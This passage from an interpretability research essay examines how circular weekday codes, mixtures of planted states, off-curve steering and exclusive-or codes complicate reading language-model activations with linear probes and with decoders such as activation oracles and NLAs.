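Natural text adds further noise. In about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were typically scattered over 0.65 ring radii within the plane, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from earlier text, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. Linear methods still identified the day almost perfectly at the weekday's own token. Accuracy dropped to near chance in most layers after that token, so choosing the right token matters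 far more here than the shape of the code.

### Mixing Monday and Wednesday

Trouble starts when two days are present at once. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Wednesday at 102.9, an equal mixture is

½(cos 0°, sin 0°) + ½(cos 102.9°, sin 102.9°) = 0.62 × (cos 51.4°, sin 51.4°)

The average of the Monday and Wednesday vectors points exactly at Tuesday, with 62% of the usual length. Tuesday therefore gets the highest score in the last row of the table, although it wasn't one of the days averaged. This happens because the circle follows the calendar, which puts Tuesday between the other two days, and not because of the accidental overlap between unrelated features that produces interference.

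The mixture is shorter than a pure Tuesday vector, which could help a decoder tell them apart. But if a researcher gives the decoder the mixture alone, rescaling makes the two vectors identical, and no training could teach the decoder to distinguish them.

Rescaling a full activation preserves the evidence that the mixture's weekday part is weaker than a full-strength Tuesday, because it changes the weekday part and everything else by the same factor. If the rest of the activation has length 3 and is perpendicular to the weekday plane, a full-strength Tuesday turns the activation about 18 degrees away from the direction of the rest, while the mixture turns it only about 12 degrees. Given the normal strength of a weekday in such a context, a decoder could distinguish the two.

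However, a short Tuesday vector could also represent uncertainty about the day. In the uncertainty experiment, activations moved towards the centre when the text was less definite about the day. Within the plane, a mixture of Monday and Wednesday would therefore look like an uncertain Tuesday. If the seven averages span six dimensions, the other dimensions must distinguish the mixture from the uncertain Tuesday, but nobody has measured whether the difference is large enough for a decoder to use.

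When Llama reads about an uncertain day, it seems to form one of two spoke-like states rather than this mixture, at least at the token that Gupta and colleagues examined. The mixture is therefore more of a problem for planted states, and a decoder that outputs "Tuesday" for a planted mixture might do better on the state Llama forms naturally.

A researcher who averages activations could accidentally create a concept vector for a state that the model rarely or never forms. For example, if half of the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average points toward Tuesday, even though few of the individual activations do.

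### Planted points off the natural curve

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it can take the activation off a curve on which natural activations lie. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows this in a language model predicting numbers that follow a bell curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations for bell curves centred on 300 and on 700, both with a spread of 100, and steered along the straight line between the two averages. When the model's predictions were centred on 500, they were spread much more widely than 100. Steering along the curve of natural activations instead kept the spread close to 100.

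Here, moving along a straight line produced a state that differed from a natural "500" in a way that affected the model's output. A decoder trained on natural activations might label this state "500", describe its unusual uncertainty, or make something up. If it made something up, that would be little evidence about whether it can read a natural "500".

For weekdays, being off the circle is less of a problem if the point has moved directly outward from the center. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral still responded to the angle at up to twice the normal radius. Gupta and colleagues found that the low-sensitivity region around each day in Llama also extended beyond the circle, up to a radius of 1.6, the largest they tested. So a planted Tuesday that is somewhat too strong should still look like Tuesday. But the usual strength in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, α = 4, is well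 outside both ranges.

Adding a vector at high strength can also prevent the confusion between days. If a researcher adds a Wednesday vector to an activation that already represents Monday, the sum points at Tuesday when the two are equally strong. When Wednesday is four times as strong as Monday, the sum points only about 14 degrees short of Wednesday, and a decoder would probably output Wednesday. A test at α = 4 would then miss a problem that appears at α = 1.

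### Exclusive-or codes

An exclusive-or code is harder to read. It stores two yes-or-no features, and the property of interest is true when exactly one of them is. Suppose a model represents whether a user answered "yes" and whether the question was phrased negatively, as in "Do you oppose this plan?". The user supports the plan if exactly one of these is true. The model may represent both features as clean directions without having a direction for support.

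A single linear score has the form

s = w₁a + w₂b + c

where w₁, w₂ and c are fixed numbers. The two cases in which the property is true, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have scores that add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. So do the two cases in which it is false, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since both pairs have the same average, no threshold can put one pair above it and the other below. Training a better linear probe on the same two features can't help. The formula a + b − 2ab does work, but it multiplies the features.

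A quadratic probe can compute this formula because it can multiply two readings. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared simple quadratic probes with linear ones on Pythia language models. The quadratic probes did better by 17–20 percentage points on a task that depends on agreement between tokens. This suggests that codes that require multiplication also matter outside toy examples.

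Real models often compute the exclusive-or and give it its own direction, which makes it linearly readable again. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites earlier work by Marks that found such directions to be common. In the small network the paper analyses, reading the exclusive-or takes weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for reading one of its inputs. Large weights amplify noise, and probe training usually discourages them, so a probe might fail to detect the exclusive-or even though its direction exists.

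A language-model decoder is nonlinear, so it should be able to learn the multiplication. The inherited-machinery argument gives another reason for optimism if the target's later layers already combine the two features. But a correct answer wouldn't show that the target had combined them, because the decoder could read the two features separately and combine them itself. Lee and Kondor raise the same concern about powerful probes in general, which may succeed by computing the answer themselves.

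The decoder might also just report the two features. That description would be faithful, and a reader could work out the exclusive-or from it. How hard an exclusive-or code is for a decoder to read therefore depends partly on what the researcher asks it to report.

Linear methods can fail for reasons other than a nonlinear code. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, across 12 tasks and 6 models. In ten of the 72 combinations, adding the vector produced the right answers, but two methods that convert activations almost directly into word scores couldn't find those answers. A small nonlinear network recovered them in five of these cases, but no method tested did in the other five.

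The researchers conclude that the five recovered cases involve a nonlinear code. However, the stronger of the two simple methods could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so an ordinary linear probe might also have recovered these cases. The researchers discounted six cases in which the nonlinear network also scored highly on a control test, because the network may have learned a shortcut.

### Whether anyone has tested decoders on these codes

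No published study appears to test whether a language-model decoder reads circular, exclusive-or or other nonlinear codes worse than linear ones. The claim that these codes make natural states harder to decode is therefore inferred from geometry and from the limits of simpler methods.

Activation oracles and NLAs are presumably trained on many weekday activations, because their training data is ordinary text. If a decoder is trained on each of the seven states paired with its name, it doesn't need to learn that the states form a circle. But none of Karvonen and colleagues' tests of their oracles isolates a circular code, and a decoder could also answer "Tuesday" correctly by using other information in the activation.

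The analogy experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues are the closest, because they gave NLAs artificial points built from several activations. Their analogies covered subjects such as capitals, currencies and verb tenses, for which adding and subtracting activations leads roughly to the right word. On a weekday circle it doesn't. For "Monday is to Tuesday as Wednesday is to Thursday", the calculation is

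h(Tuesday) + h(Wednesday) − h(Monday)

Within the plane, the resulting vector is 6 degrees from Wednesday and 45 degrees from Thursday. An NLA that read it accurately would output "Wednesday", which the analogy test would mark wrong. High scores on capitals therefore don't show whether NLAs can read circular codes, and neither would low scores on weekdays.

Even if a decoder could read weekdays, it might fail on other nonlinear codes. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence of a linear code for one feature doesn't establish one for another, and the same caution applies to reading nonlinear codes. Weekdays are probably an easy case because there are only seven and their names are common. A continuous quantity may take values that weren't in the decoder's training data, and reading an exclusive-or code may require a combination that the decoder never learned.

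Researchers can't tell from a decoder's output which kind of code it has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs describe what an activation contains but give no insight into the geometry of representations. An explanation that mentions Tuesday looks the same whether the target stores Tuesday on a ring, on a spoke or along a direction of its own. Researchers would have to identify the code some other way before they could say whether it made decoding harder.
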